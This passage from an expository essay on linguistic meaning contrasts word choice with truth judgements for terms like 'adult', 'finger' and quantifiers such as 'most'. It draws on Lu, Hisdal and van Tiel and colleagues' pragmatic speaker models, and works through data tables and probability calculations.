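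We could rule out the incorrect function by allowing only functions that never fall as age rises. The best fit is then the correct function, which has a value of 1 for all three adult bands. But this works because we already know something about the meaning of "adult".

Lu's better remedy is to use negative labels as well. Calling a 25-year-old "young" does not deny that the person is an adult. Lu therefore learns from cases labelled "adult" or "not an adult", and treats cases with neither label as unclear. Suppose our guards also say "not an adult", but only of children. We can then add the average information that the two labels convey.

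| Truth function for "adult" | From "adult" | From "not an adult" | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.51 | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| Incorrect: 0, 1, 0.60, 0.33 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.62 |

The correct function now does better. Although the guards seldom call a 70-year-old "adult", the relevant evidence about truth is that they never say "not an adult".

### Choosing a word and judging it true

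An experimenter can ask about words in two ways. In a labelling experiment, participants see a person and choose one word from a list. In a yes-no experiment, they say whether a given word applies. For a 70-year-old, our guards would choose "adult" about 7% of the time in the labelling experiment, but should say yes to it every time in the yes-no experiment.

The computer scientist Ellen Hisdal defined an object's degree of membership as a person's estimate of the probability that the object would be given the label in an everyday situation of uncertainty. The definition appears in *Are grades of membership probabilities?* (1988), with "tall" as the example, and in *Interpretative versus prescriptive fuzzy set theory* (1994). Hisdal's degrees for a single object add up to 1 across the labels, as they do in fuzzy clustering algorithms, which sort objects into groups. This is reasonable when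 only one of the labels can be true, but with our guards' vocabulary it would make a 70-year-old an adult to degree 0.07.

Everyday speech has many such cases. *Reasoning in Reference Games* discusses the sentence "I hurt my finger", which suggests that the speaker did not hurt a thumb. But most people have ten fingers, so thumbs must count as fingers. Speakers avoid calling a thumb a "finger" because "thumb" is short and more informative. "I hurt my toe" suggests much less strongly that the big toe was not hurt, because "big toe" is a less convenient alternative. If we estimated meanings from use alone, we would conclude that "finger" is nearly false of thumbs, while "toe" is still largely true of big toes.

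Yes-no answers can vary too. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed about items such as bookends, and often changed their answers between sessions. The share of yes answers for bookends could reflect partial truth or a boundary that moves, and the experiment does not show which. But the students could accept "furniture" even if another word described the item better.

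Lu connects the formula with Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that meaning lies in use. The failure with "adult" does not refute that idea, because people also use the word when they answer yes to the question of whether a 70-year-old is an adult.

### Sharp meanings and gradual use

Linguists have tried to separate whether an expression is true from whether speakers choose it by modelling both. Van Tiel, Franke and Sauerland, in *Probabilistic pragmatics explains gradience and focality in natural language quantification*, showed 600 people displays of 432 circles, each red or black. Each participant described ten displays by completing the sentence "___ of the circles are red", and the instructions discouraged exact numbers. The analysis covered the 17 expressions that made up 87% of the answers, including "some", "most" and "hardly any".

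People's use of these words had no clear boundaries and peaked within a small part of the range where standard logical definitions make the words true. Lu's formula would treat each word as fully true where its use peaks and partly true around that peak. Van Tiel and colleagues compared that kind of account with one in which a word is either true or false.

In their threshold account, a word such as "most" is true from some number of red circles upwards and false below it. In their prototype account, each word has a best number, and its degree of truth falls gradually on either side. They combined each account with two kinds of speaker. For a literal speaker, the probability of choosing word m for a display with t red circles is proportional to

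salience of m × truth of m at t,

where salience is how readily the word comes to mind. For a pragmatic speaker, who also wants to be informative, it is proportional to

salience of m × L(t|m)^α.

Here L(t|m) is the probability a listener assigns to t after taking m as true, and a higher α means a stronger preference for informative words. Suppose all 432 circles are red. If "all" is true only of that display, a listener who hears it assigns the correct number a probability of 1. If "some" is true of every number from 1 to 432, a listener who hears it assigns the correct number a probability of 1/432. Both words are true of the display, but the pragmatic speaker strongly prefers "all".

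The models also allowed for people's imprecise estimates of large numbers, which make the use of a word change gradually near its cutoff even if its meaning is sharp. Van Tiel and colleagues measured this imprecision in a separate experiment with 20 people. They then fitted the models to the 600 participants' answers and tested them on 200 new participants. Another 200 people rated how well the participants' words and the models' words described the displays, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants' words averaged 74.6.

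| Model | Fit to new answers (higher is better) | Rating below participants' words |
|---|---|---|
| Literal speaker, thresholds | −1717 | 2.25 |
| Literal speaker, prototypes | −1660 | 0.99 |
| Pragmatic speaker, thresholds | −1625 | 0.77 |
| Pragmatic speaker, prototypes | −1675 | 1.41 |

Thresholds did worst with a literal speaker but best with a pragmatic one, and the pragmatic threshold model was the only one whose words were not rated significantly worse than people's own. So words can have sharp truth conditions even if their use is gradual.

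A second study gave a closer result. In *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022) asked 255 people to describe, without using numbers, the chance of drawing a red marble from a vase of 100. They analysed 26 expressions, such as "possible" and "a good chance". This time the pragmatic model with prototypes came first, but its lead of 6.4 over the pragmatic model with thresholds was smaller than the standard error of 8.0. The literal model with thresholds was 63.2 behind.

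Neither study asked participants whether a description was true. Van Tiel and colleagues inferred the thresholds from people's word choices and from assumptions about how speakers choose words. The ratings were closer to direct judgements of truth, but a true description can still get a poor rating, as "some" might when every circle is red.

### Data that would identify both

Two quite different models can produce exactly our guards' uneven use of "adult". In the first, "adult" is fully true of every adult, and each of the words "youth", "middle-aged" and "elderly" is true of one age band only. The speakers are pragmatic, with α equal to 1, and assume that listeners know the population's age structure. For a 70-year-old, "elderly" would make a listener certain of the age band, while "adult" would give the right band a probability of 0.214. If "elderly" is three times as salient as "adult",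 the speakers say "adult" with probability

0.214 / (0.214 + 3) = 0.067,

which is the required 1 in 15. Giving "youth" 1.71 times and "middle-aged" 2.62 times the salience of "adult" produces the other two rates, 20% and 12%.

In the second model, speakers are literal and the other three words are each four times as salient as "adult". "Adult" itself is true to degree 1 for people aged 18 to 39, 0.55 for those aged 40 to 64 and 0.29 for those aged 65 or over. For a 70-year-old the probability of "adult" is

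0.29 / (0.29 + 4) = 0.067,

and the other rates match as well. No number of further labels from the same guards could show which model is right.

Offering the guards only "adult" and "not an adult", with equal salience, would distinguish the two models. They would call every 70-year-old "adult" under the first model, but only 29% of them under the second. Lu's original door example includes both the labelling task, which gives P(y|x), and the yes-no task, which gives T(y|x).

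Yes-no answers need some checking, because people may also say no to a sentence that is true but misleading. Asking whether one sentence follows from another can help. Before fitting their models to the circles, van Tiel and colleagues asked 120 people to judge arguments such as whether "most of the people play cards" follows from "most of the people play poker". The answers showed whether each word sets a lower or an upper limit, without requiring anyone to choose the best word for a display. For "adult", one could ask whether "Ann is an adult" follows from "Ann is 70". Someone who says yes accepts that the word applies to her, even if they would normally call her "elderly".
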